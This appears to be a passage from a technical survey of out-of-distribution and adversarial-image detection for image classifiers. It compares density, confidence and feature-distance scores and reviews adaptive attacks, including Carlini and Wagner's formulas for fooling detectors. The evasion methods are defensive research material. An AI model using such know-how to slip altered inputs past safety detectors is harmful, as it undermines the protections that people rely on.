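- Another transformation leaves the overall distribution exactly as it was but swaps the densities of a chosen normal input and a chosen outlier. Converting data to a standard bell curve, as Glow does, therefore does not settle which points are outliers.

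They also show that scoring by density can fail on ordinary pixel values. In a picture of 15,625 pixels, nearly all are shades of black spread over a fairly wide range of colours, and about one in 1,000 is white. The white pixels stand out to any viewer, but they all fall within a range of colours a thousand times narrower, so their density equals that of the black ones. A perfect density model instead flags a shade of dark grey that is even rarer and that nobody would notice.

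Le Lan and Dinh argue that the pixel format is itself the result of arbitrary choices about sensors, processing and resizing, even though nobody scrambles real images to confuse a detector. Their proofs don't rule out that density in pixel space could work, but they show that any success would depend on the representation happening to suit the task, which a designer would have to justify separately.

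Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to models that estimate the true distribution badly, rather than to typicality. If no CIFAR-10 image could be a house number, the true density of every house number is zero, and a perfect model would detect them all. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) also argues that high densities for outliers should be expected when the model has the wrong form. For instance, if half the data lie close to −1 and half close to +1, the best-fitting single bell curve peaks at 0, where there are no data.

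The two sides disagree mainly about whether normal data and outliers overlap. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath assume that they do not. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the faintest Gaussian noise in the images gives every possible image some probability, which brings back the problem of units. Estimation error seems a good explanation for house numbers, which are absent from CIFAR-10, but a less convincing one for anomalies that are rare members of the normal population, such as an unusual medical scan. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which outliers matter, so a method with a better model would still need them.

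### Comparing two probabilities

A score can directly include an assumption about outliers. By Bayes' rule, how likely an input x is to be an outlier depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), where p(x|OOD) is the density of x among outliers. The score −log p(x) uses only the denominator, which does not determine the ratio. Changing the units multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection does not apply to the ratio.

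Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with normal data drawn from N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers drawn from N(2,1). The logarithm of the ratio is 2x − 2, so larger values of x are always more suspicious. The score −log p(x) is x²/2 plus a constant, so −2 and 2 get the same score, even though −2 is strong evidence that the input is normal. With a perfect model of the normal data, this score has an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the ratio.

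A worse model of the normal data can be better at detection. If an engineer wrongly models the normal data as N(−5,1), the score rises with x across practically all the data, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio and its AUROC is 0.92. Li and colleagues found the same conflict between fit and detection in real models. When they fitted Gaussians to the features of an ImageNet classifier, detection improved steadily as they made the fit worse. Among flows trained on CelebA faces, those that modeled faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

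They also describe a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will assign any given dog about one hundredth the probability of a cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect cars.

In practice p(x|OOD) is unknown, so designers substitute a background density. Using −log p(x) alone is equivalent to choosing a uniform background, which treats outliers as random static. House numbers look nothing like static, which helps explain why the score misses them. The Glow figures suggest how much a better background could help. SVHN images average 2.389 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model and 2.057 under a model trained on SVHN, so comparing the two models favours SVHN by about 1,020 bits per image. However, a designer who already had a collection of the outliers could train a classifier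 to recognise them.

Researchers have proposed several backgrounds that do not require such a collection:

- Likelihood ratio: Ren and colleagues (2019) train a second model on disturbed copies of the normal data. The disturbance destroys much of the content but keeps general background statistics, which then largely cancel in the ratio.
- Complexity correction: Serrà and colleagues (2019) subtract the length of the image, in bits, after ordinary compression. Suppose a compressor needs 12,000 bits for a house number and 18,000 for a photograph. Glow's averages of 7,339 and 10,641 bits become −4,661 and −7,359, and the house number is now the more suspicious image.
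- Likelihood regret: Xiao and colleagues tune the model further on the single input under test and measure how much its probability rises. As *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) explains, the score is the log ratio between the tuned and original models.

Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that ratios are a principled method, not just a fix for broken density scores. How well the ratios work still depends on the background. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several scores on a VAE trained on FashionMNIST. The figures below are AUROCs, and the regret column shows the version that tunes the VAE's encoder.

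| Foreign images | Plain density | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 | 0.961 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 | 0.992 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| LSUN (rooms and buildings) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 | 0.995 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 | 0.999 |

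Two of the repairs fixed the failure on MNIST but created new ones. The likelihood ratio fell almost to chance on house numbers, which plain density had handled well. The complexity correction did no better than chance on random noise, probably because noise barely compresses, so the correction subtracts a lot. Likelihood regret did well throughout this test and beat the paper's own method on average, but it requires a new round of optimisation for every input. Its good results on small grey images also don't show that it would work on large colour photographs.

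### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have since overtaken flows and VAEs at generating images. Training adds random noise to images at many strengths, and the model learns to estimate the added noise. Its average error on a given image, called the diffusion loss, approximates a bound on −log p(x), so it can serve as the same kind of suspiciousness score.

Better image generation has not solved the problem. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. Scoring images by the model's loss detected photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on Describable Textures, a collection of close-ups of patterns such as stripes. The model often restored noisy textures accurately, evidently because a network trained to continue edges and repeat patterns can also do so in images of things that were not in its training data.

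*The Signal in the Noise* instead tests the noise that a generative model associates with an image. If the model has turned normal images into lists of independent random numbers, then one normal image supplies thousands of draws from a known distribution, the bell curve. A goodness-of-fit test can check whether an image's numbers match that distribution, which gives the detector much more information than a single density and lets it judge images one at a time. But Le Lan and Dinh's third result still applies, so an individual outlier may not look wrong even if the noise matches the bell curve perfectly across all normal data.

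### Detecting adversarial images

Adversarial images are in some ways easier for density scores to detect than out-of-distribution images. Models that respond mainly to local pixel patterns are poor at detecting pictures of the wrong kind of object, but an attacker's perturbation disturbs those patterns.

Song, Kim and colleagues introduced PixelDefend in 2017. It uses a PixelCNN to compare the density of each input with the densities of the N training images. If k training images have a density no higher than the input's, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), and the detector treats low p-values as suspicious. With 50,000 training images, an input that is at least as probable as only 499 of them has a p-value of 1%. The test is one-sided, so an image of a house number with a higher density than most CIFAR-10 photographs would pass easily.

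To clean its inputs, PixelDefend also moved each pixel, within a small budget, towards values with higher probability under the PixelCNN. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated this cleaning step in 2018. It gave no useful gradient, so they ran it as usual but calculated the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. With an L-infinity budget of about 8/255, they reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%. That figure is for the cleaning step alone, but an attacker can also target the p-value test by adding the PixelCNN's density to the loss.

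A more recent detector uses a diffusion model to find the direction in which an image would become more probable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, define

S(x) = average over noise levels t of ∇ₓ log pₜ(x),

where pₜ is the density of images after noise of level t. "Score" here is the diffusion literature's word for this gradient, and S(x) is a list of numbers as long as the image itself. The detector works in three steps:

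1. It adds increasing amounts of noise to the test image and to a set of natural images.
2. A ready-made diffusion model estimates the gradient at each noise level, and the detector averages these for each image.
3. It compares the test image's average with those of the natural images, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. The less they resemble each other, the more suspicious the image.

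If natural images followed a bell curve, an adversarial perturbation would shift the average gradient in proportion to the perturbation. Averaging over noise levels also makes the detector less sensitive to the choice of level. In one CIFAR-10 test, the AUROC of a detector that used the gradient's length at a single level fell from 0.98 to 0.76 when the level changed from 20 to 50 (out of 1,000). The full method's AUROC stayed above 0.99 when it averaged over the first 20 or the first 50 levels, but was only 0.70 with the first five.

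With a budget of 4/255, the full method detected all twelve attacks almost perfectly. Its AUROC was at least 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 1.000 on ImageNet, where the classifier was a ResNet-50. At 1/255 on ImageNet, the AUROC ranged from 0.955 to nearly 1. The method uses more than density, because the comparison in its third step includes a network trained on 20,000 adversarial images, though these came from only two versions of the fast gradient sign method. Each test used only 500 natural images, far too few to confirm a false alarm rate of one in 10,500, the rate required in the earlier example with rare attacks. Checking an ImageNet photograph took 2.4 seconds on one graphics card, so checking a million would take about four weeks.

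Most of these attacks were not designed to evade the detector. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call two of them adaptive, but those adapt only to the classifier. The researchers also ran one white-box test on CIFAR-10 in which the attacker maximised the classifier's loss minus α times the suspiciousness score. With α = 0, the attack fooled the classifier 96% of the time and the detector's AUROC was 1.000. Raising α to 1 lowered the AUROC to 0.915, but the attack then fooled the classifier only 4% of the time.

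The test does not establish their conclusion that the detector is robust, because a sensible attacker would choose a value of α between the extremes. At α = 0.0001 the AUROC had already dropped to 0.930, but they do not report how often the attack succeeded at that value, nor do they give a joint success rate. Their iterative attacks ran for only five steps unless stated otherwise, and a stronger search might find images that fool both the classifier and the detector.

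## Scoring inputs by a classifier's confidence and internal features

Scoring inputs by the logits and features that a classifier already computes takes less work than scoring them by density, which requires training a generative model alongside the classifier. Most scores of this kind add only a formula and leave the trained network unchanged, so an engineer can apply them to a network that someone else trained.

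### Confidence, maximum logit and energy

Three scores use only the logits z₁, …, z_K of the K classes:

- Maximum softmax probability: s(x) = −max p_k, where p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)). This is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline with the sign flipped.
- Maximum logit: s(x) = −max z_k.
- Energy: s(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a network with three classes produces logits of (8, 0, 0) for one image and (2, −6, −6) for another. Its softmax confidence is 0.9993 for both, because the second set of logits is the first with 6 subtracted from each. But the maximum logits are 8 and 2, and the energies are about −8 and −2, so the second image is more suspicious by either score. These scores can help detect unfamiliar inputs, which often activate the network's features weakly. Because each logit is a weighted sum of features, the largest logit for such an input tends to be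 low even when one class has a clear lead.

Energy equals the log-confidence minus the maximum logit. When the confidence is nearly 1, its logarithm is close to 0, so energy is close to the negative of the maximum logit and adds almost no information to it. Energy and the negative maximum logit differ most when many classes have similar logits. If all 1,000 ImageNet classes have a logit of 0, the energy is −log 1,000, or about −6.9. An image with one logit of 6.9 and all the others far below 0 has about the same energy, although the network's confidence is nearly 1 for that image and only 0.001 for the first.

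Ordinary training does not control the energy of normal images. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y for the correct label y, and adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not this loss. If normal images have low energy, that is a by-product of training.

### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues applied to this problem in 2018, measures how far an input's features are from those of the nearest class. The designer computes the average feature vector μ_c of the training images in each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how images vary around their own class's average. The score is

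s(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

With two uncorrelated features whose variances are 9 and 0.25, a point 3 units from the nearest average scores 9/9 = 1 if it differs along the first feature and 9/0.25 = 36 if it differs along the second. The score therefore gives a lot of weight to directions in which normal images barely vary, whether or not outliers differ from normal images in those directions.

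The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single bell curve fitted to all the training images regardless of class. The result compares two densities, like the likelihood ratios for generative models, and variation that all images share largely cancels. Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* (2025) instead rescales every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the bell curves. Vector length strongly affects the ordinary score, so outliers with short feature vectors can pass as normal. Rescaling exposes these outliers and makes the features fit the assumed bell curves better.

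Nearest-neighbour distance does not assume that the features of normal images follow a distribution of any particular shape. The detector finds the k feature vectors closest to the input's features in a reference set of normal images. The score can be the average distance to these k vectors or just the distance to the k-th closest. Storing and searching the reference set takes a lot of memory and computation. For ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and ResNet-50, a standard network with 2,048 features, the set contains about 2.5 billion numbers.

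Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the same distances but measures how quickly neighbours accumulate as the radius grows. If points lie on a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in about four times as many neighbours. If they fill a solid, it takes in about eight times as many. The growth rate therefore reveals the dimension, and the usual estimate is

LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) · (log(r₁/r_k) + … + log(r_k/r_k))].

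Distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give an LID of 3.3, while distances of 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give 19. Multiplying all the distances by ten doesn't change the LID, because it depends only on their ratios. An input that has moved away from the normal images in an unusual direction is almost equally far from all of them, so its LID is high. Detectors often calculate LID at several layers of the network and train a small classifier on the results, which requires examples of attacks.

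### Which scores do best

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods under common conditions. They divided the outliers into near-OOD collections, which are hard to tell from the normal data, and far-OOD collections, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, the near group consists of other small photographs of objects, and the far group includes digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, they grouped the collections by how poorly detectors had performed on them, so results on the near group are lower partly by definition. The table gives AUROCs for some of the scores, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. ASH, the last score in the table, alters the network's activations for each input before computing an energy.

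| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
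| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

Nearest-neighbour distance was the best of these on CIFAR-10. ASH was the worst there but the best on ImageNet, so a score chosen on one data set could easily do poorly on another. Replacing confidence with the maximum logit or energy helped on ImageNet's far group and made almost no difference on its near group.

The detectors also reacted to changes that don't affect the correct label. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the ImageNet classes to the normal images, the confidence baseline's AUROC on the near group fell from 0.760 to 0.608. A system that rejects inputs based on these scores would reject many images that the classifier could have labelled correctly, such as blurry photos of dogs.

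The scores rank differently on newer networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores on eight networks, with ImageNet as the normal data and 15 collections of outliers, one of them new. On EVA02-L, the network with the best average results, the Mahalanobis score with rescaled features had the lowest miss rate on six of the 14 existing collections, and no other score led on more than two. On the new collection, ASH and related scores were the weakest group.

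Pretraining on more images helped a great deal. At a 5% false alarm rate, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet missed an average of 57.1% of the outliers in those 14 collections, while EVA02-L missed 21.2%. DINOv3-7B has about 22 times as many parameters as EVA02-L but missed 27.8%, so size alone does not explain the difference. These averages use whichever of the 21 scores worked best on each collection, which a designer could not know in advance.

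Some of the gain may come from overlap between the training and test images. EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset related to ImageNet, and several of the outlier collections come from ImageNet-21k. Li and colleagues found a sudden jump in AUROC on one such collection among networks that had trained on ImageNet-21k. But the benefit extends to outliers from other sources. ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, missed 9.8% of the outliers in OpenImage-O, compared with 44.9% for the ResNet-50.

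Rozumnyi and colleagues made their new collection from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. It contains 655 validation images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet labels an electric ray. These images went through the same collection process as the normal ones, so a detector cannot exploit a difference in source or style. The lowest miss rate for any combination of classifier and score was 64.4%.

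### Unusual features, uncertain labels and new classes

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring formulas will not solve the problem, because a classifier trained only on normal classes may never learn what distinguishes them from anything else. Feature distances measure whether the network represents an input unusually, and logit scores measure whether its prediction is uncertain. An input from a different source may have an ordinary representation and a confident prediction, in which case both kinds of score would miss it.

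They demonstrate this with a ResNet-18 trained on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. The network labelled 95% of test images correctly. When they used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The training task had not required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs.

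To estimate how much of this overlap occurs in larger networks, they paired each of four networks trained on ImageNet with each of three collections of outliers. For each pair, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of normal images from those of outliers. This "oracle" learns from labelled examples of the same kind of outliers it is tested on, which a real detector lacks. They tested it on new images and called the remaining error, 1 minus its AUROC, irreducible.

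A detector that has never seen the outliers could outperform an oracle linear classifier trained on them, but probably not by much. A linear classifier can only produce flat boundaries, whereas Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores can produce curved ones, and earlier layers of the network may contain information that the final features lose.

Another part of the error comes from features that are irrelevant to the outliers and add noise to the distance. Li and colleagues found the main directions in which the features vary and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever gave the best Mahalanobis AUROC for each collection of outliers. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that helped most with one collection could make detection worse on others, so choosing them well requires knowing the outliers in advance.

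Logit scores depend on the same features and also fail in other ways. Across 14 networks and the three collections, the confidence baseline missed an average of 66.5% of outliers at a 5% false alarm rate. Maximum logit, energy and entropy (how evenly the probabilities are spread) each missed over 60%. Networks were about as confident on close-ups of stripes as on normal photographs. When Li and colleagues restricted the normal data to ImageNet photographs that show several objects, the AUROC for detecting one collection fell to around 0.6, because the networks were also unsure how to label those photographs.

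The averages include small, older networks, but the largest network also had this problem. That network, the ViT-G/14 version of DINOv2, has over a billion parameters and learned from 142 million unlabelled images. With the maximum logit, it missed 34.4% of texture images and 44.8% of ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes that ImageNet lacks. Even the oracle had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD with this network's features. The oracle's error fell only slowly as networks grew, and a wide gap remained between the oracle and the best practical score.

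Their test on language is less convincing. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of the sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI, at a 5% false alarm rate. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may well label many of its pairs correctly. Accepting them is a mistake only if the aim is to detect any change of source.

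Combining the predictions of several networks, or of many plausible settings of one network's weights, does not remove the basic difficulty. These methods also measure uncertainty about the weights, but that uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. If a classifier were trained on unlimited pictures of cats and trucks, the uncertainty would disappear, even though pictures of dogs would still be outliers.

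### Faulty benchmarks and missing knowledge

Some of the errors in these studies come from the benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces poor results on one near-OOD benchmark to a class that the benchmark counted as an outlier even though the network had trained on it. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, well below chance, to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, which describes limits that, unlike a flaw in one benchmark, cannot be removed.

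In 2023 Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein checked samples of 11 popular collections by hand and found that some images showed ImageNet classes, a milder form of the same problem. They released the samples without those images, and Rozumnyi and colleagues tested detectors on both the full collections and the cleaned samples. On the cleaned samples, EVA02-L's miss rate fell from 22.6% to 12.2% on average and from 21.2% to 9.7% on textures. Li and colleagues' figures for textures are therefore probably too high as well. But bad labels cannot explain all the errors, because Li and colleagues' logit scores did worst on ImageNet-OOD, whose makers had inspected every image. The 655 images in the new collection were also carefully checked, and classifiers missed most of them.

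Tests with vision-language models suggest that what detectors often lack is knowledge of the outliers. These models place images and phrases in the same feature space, so a designer can describe possible outliers in words. The detector compares an image with the 1,000 ImageNet class names and with a list of other names, and its suspiciousness score is the share of the total similarity that falls on the other names. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists with eight models on their 655 images:

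| Other names in the list | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5,000 words from WordNet, a lexical database | 74.6% |
| 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, suggested by GPT-5.4 | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the outliers | 13.8% |

No designer would have the last list, but the result shows that the models' features contained most of the information needed to detect these images. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the right features depend on the outliers. The result also suggests that indistinguishable features are less of an obstacle for models that have learned about far more than the normal classes.

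### Training on outliers

A designer can supply some of the missing knowledge during training. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, trains the network to be unsure about a collection of outliers. The loss is

L = average of CE(f(x), y) over normal images + α · average of CE(f(x′), u) over outliers.

CE is cross-entropy, f(x) is the network's output, α weights the second term, and u is a target that gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, an outlier's loss before weighting is lowest, about 2.30, when the network gives each class 10%. The loss is about 6.12 if the network gives one class 99% and divides the rest evenly among the other nine.

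Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, with images from 597 ImageNet classes as the outliers. Its AUROC rose from 0.880 to 0.948 on the near group and from 0.907 to 0.960 on the far group. Its accuracy on ordinary test images fell only from 95.06% to 94.63%. For a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, the near AUROC rose only from 0.833 to 0.848, and the far AUROC fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method helps mainly when the training outliers resemble the test outliers.

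Li and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and found that outlier exposure improved detection on most collections, though not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the training outliers. But it had a larger drawback, reducing accuracy by over 10% when photographs of the familiar classes came from other sources or had corruptions such as blur and fog. They attribute this drop to training the network to be uncertain about such a broad range of images. The method may suit a system that sends unusual images to a person, but it is a poor choice for one that must still classify familiar objects accurately in conditions such as fog.

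Adding an explicit "other" class also depends on the training outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

### Small changes that reverse the ranking

No one altered the outliers discussed so far to evade the score. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked some of the strongest detectors of the time. He used a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 to detect CIFAR-10 images, which is hard because both collections contain small photographs of everyday objects. With Mahalanobis distance, the network reached an AUROC of 0.980, compared with about 0.96 for people.

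The attack works like the fast gradient sign method but follows the gradient of the suspiciousness score instead of the classifier's loss. Fort took 30 small steps on each of 128 CIFAR-10 images to lower its score. The table shows the result when no pixel value changes by more than 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record.

| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
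| Maximum softmax probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP with the names of both sets of classes | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

By three of the four scores, the altered outliers usually looked more normal than real normal images. The attack also works in the other direction. Fort changed a normal photograph of a crab so that its Mahalanobis score rose from about 1,000 to about 2,800, which is typical of an outlier. An attacker could therefore get outliers past the detector or overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms.

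The attack is easier because the network enlarges each 32-by-32 image to 384 by 384 pixels, which let Fort adjust 442,368 values instead of 3,072. Fort found that lower resolutions made detectors harder to fool, as did averaging the scores of several detectors. The relative Mahalanobis distance held up best, but a simple attack on 128 images is weak evidence that it would withstand a stronger one. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, 2020) had already fooled earlier detectors with small changes, and responded by including attacked images in training.

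### GeoDetect and vision-language models

Feature distances remain popular for detecting adversarial images. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to vision-language models such as CLIP. It compares an image's embedding, the feature vector the model assigns to it, with the embeddings of clean images. The score can be the nearest-neighbour distance, LID, Mahalanobis distance or a kernel density estimate, which adds up small bell curves centred on the clean embeddings.

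They justify the method by observing that clean embeddings vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest, so the embeddings lie close to a thin surface. An attack that maximises the statistical difference from clean embeddings should push an image's embedding off that surface. They prove that if an altered embedding is more than three times as far from the surface as any clean one, it is also farther, on average, from random clean embeddings than an unaltered one is. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a smaller displacement that still fools the model.

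Detection was often nearly perfect against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. With a version of CLIP and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on all five image collections, while a confidence score ranged from 0.41 to 0.96. But when an attack targeted the joint image-text embedding of a model called ALBEF, the nearest-neighbour AUROC on ImageNet fell to 0.519. The score uses only the image embedding, which that attack does not target. Mahalanobis distance did better, at 0.814.

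Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks on matching images with captions. The attacker knew the model and the score but not which clean images the detector would use for comparison. It maximised the attack's usual objective minus 0.1 times the suspiciousness score. The figures below are AUROCs for attacks on images alone, using Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. The two CLIP models use different kinds of network to process the image.

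| Model | Nearest neighbour, ordinary attack | Nearest neighbour, adaptive attack | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.985 | 0.838 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 1.000 | 0.612 | 0.994 | 0.316 |
| ALBEF | 0.998 | 0.514 | 0.950 | 0.718 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe GeoDetect as robust to these attacks, but the nearest-neighbour score fell close to chance on ALBEF, and LID fell well below chance on one version of CLIP. LID did better on a second dataset, COCO, where its AUROC was between 0.838 and 0.947 for all models and attacks.

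Even those higher figures may overstate the detector's performance. When the attack targeted ALBEF's joint embedding on Flickr30k, LID's AUROC was 0.743 against the ordinary version and 0.898 against the adaptive one, so the attack designed to evade detection was easier to detect. The adaptive test used smaller reference batches for this model, which may explain some of the difference. But an attacker can always use the ordinary attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse is probably a poor search, and its results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform against a good one.

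## Ten early detectors of adversarial images and the attacks that defeated them

In 2016 and 2017, researchers proposed detectors for adversarial images and tested them mostly against simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger search to attack the ten methods proposed in the first seven papers, and found that none was secure. They had to rebuild seven of the methods because no public code was available.

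The methods rely on five signs that an image is suspicious: a second network flags it, it has unusual values in directions where natural images barely vary, its batch differs statistically from another batch, its features fall where the classifier's features have low density, or predictions disagree when the network or the image is perturbed. Two of the ten, dimensionality reduction and blurring, change the image before it reaches the classifier and never reject anything, so they are not really detectors.

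A new detector would need its own test, because breaking ten detectors doesn't prove that an eleventh would fail. Carlini and Wagner conclude only that there are "no known intrinsic properties that differentiate adversarial examples from regular images". They tested small images, from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and had to design a new attack for several of the detectors.

### Adding a penalty for being detected

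An attacker who faces a detector wants an image that is close to the original, gets the wrong label and has a low suspiciousness score. Carlini and Wagner combine these aims in one quantity to minimise:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′))

The squared distance and the loss ℓ come from their attack on undefended classifiers, in which ℓ falls as the classifier's output for the target class t rises relative to its outputs for the other classes. The new term, ℓ_D, is a penalty for being detected, which is positive while the detector's score is too high and zero otherwise.

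The main difficulty is choosing ℓ_D. If the constant c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image never gets the wrong label or never evades the detector, and if c is too large, the image changes much more than necessary. When a penalty varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single value of c works throughout.

Penalties based on softmax probabilities have very weak gradients when the classifier is confident. The slope of a class's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.0001 when p is 99.99%, about 2,500 times smaller. Carlini and Wagner therefore build their losses from logits where they can.

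### Training a network to recognise attacks

The most direct way to build a detector is to generate adversarial images and train a network to recognise them. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) gave an MNIST classifier an eleventh class for adversarial images. The network put over 99.7% of fast gradient images in this class when the changes were large. It also caught 84% of images from the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which alters only the few pixels that do most to produce the wrong label. It wrongly flagged about 0.5% of normal digits as adversarial. Detection depended heavily on the attack used in training, and a network trained only on fast gradient images caught less than 10% of JSMA images.

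Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, instead trained a separate network to distinguish adversarial images from normal ones, and reported over 99% accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The network had a similar weakness. After training on CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values had changed by 0.03, it caught 99.97% of new images with changes of that size but only 0.3% of those with changes of 0.01. When Gong and colleagues altered adversarial images a second time to fool the network, it still caught practically all of them, and they concluded that it was robust to such attacks.

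The detector that Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) proposed in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* reads the activations in a middle layer of the classifier instead of the pixels. They also designed an adaptive attack, in which each step moves the image in the direction

(1 − σ) · sign(∇ₓ J_cls) + σ · sign(∇ₓ J_det),

where J_cls and J_det are the losses of the classifier and the detector, and σ sets how much of the step goes towards evasion. With a budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10 and σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the images correctly. Metzen and colleagues then trained a new detector on attacks that adapted to it throughout training. Its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ, but a detector that catches 70% of attacks and flags 30% of normal images also has an accuracy of 70% on an even mix.

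Carlini and Wagner began with their ordinary attack, which ignores the detector, and trained the detectors on examples of it. On MNIST, Grosse's network caught 98.5% of the adversarial images and labelled half of the rest correctly, so the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. Gong's detector caught 98%. Both did badly on CIFAR-10, with the 40% false alarm rate mentioned earlier. The best version of Metzen's detector they could train caught 81% at a false alarm rate of 28%, although it had caught 99% of the simpler attacks.

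Adaptive attacks did much better. Grosse's detector is one of the classifier's own outputs, so the attacker doesn't need to add a penalty for being detected. If an image's largest logit belongs to the wrong digit, the network hasn't assigned the image to the adversarial class. The ordinary attack, aimed at the eleven-class network, succeeded every time, and the mean L2 distortion (the distance from the original image) rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

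To attack a separate detector, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single function G with one extra class:

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes, and G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max Z_F(x).

Z_F is the classifier's list of logits, and Z_D is the detector's output, which is positive for images it classifies as adversarial. If the classifier's logits are 5, 2 and 1 and the detector's output is 0.5, the extra logit is (0.5 + 1) × 5 = 7.5, so G outputs the adversarial class. If the detector's output is −0.4, the extra logit is 3, so G outputs the ordinary label. An attack that makes G output a wrong ordinary label therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. G also changes roughly in proportion to the logits, so a single value of c works.

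This attack succeeded every time against Gong's detector and also defeated Metzen's. The failure of Gong and colleagues' second round of attack was therefore due more to the weakness of their search than to the strength of the detector. Carlini and Wagner trained Metzen's detector in the same way as Gong's, on a fixed set of attacks, so their result does not cover the version that Metzen and colleagues trained on adaptive attacks.

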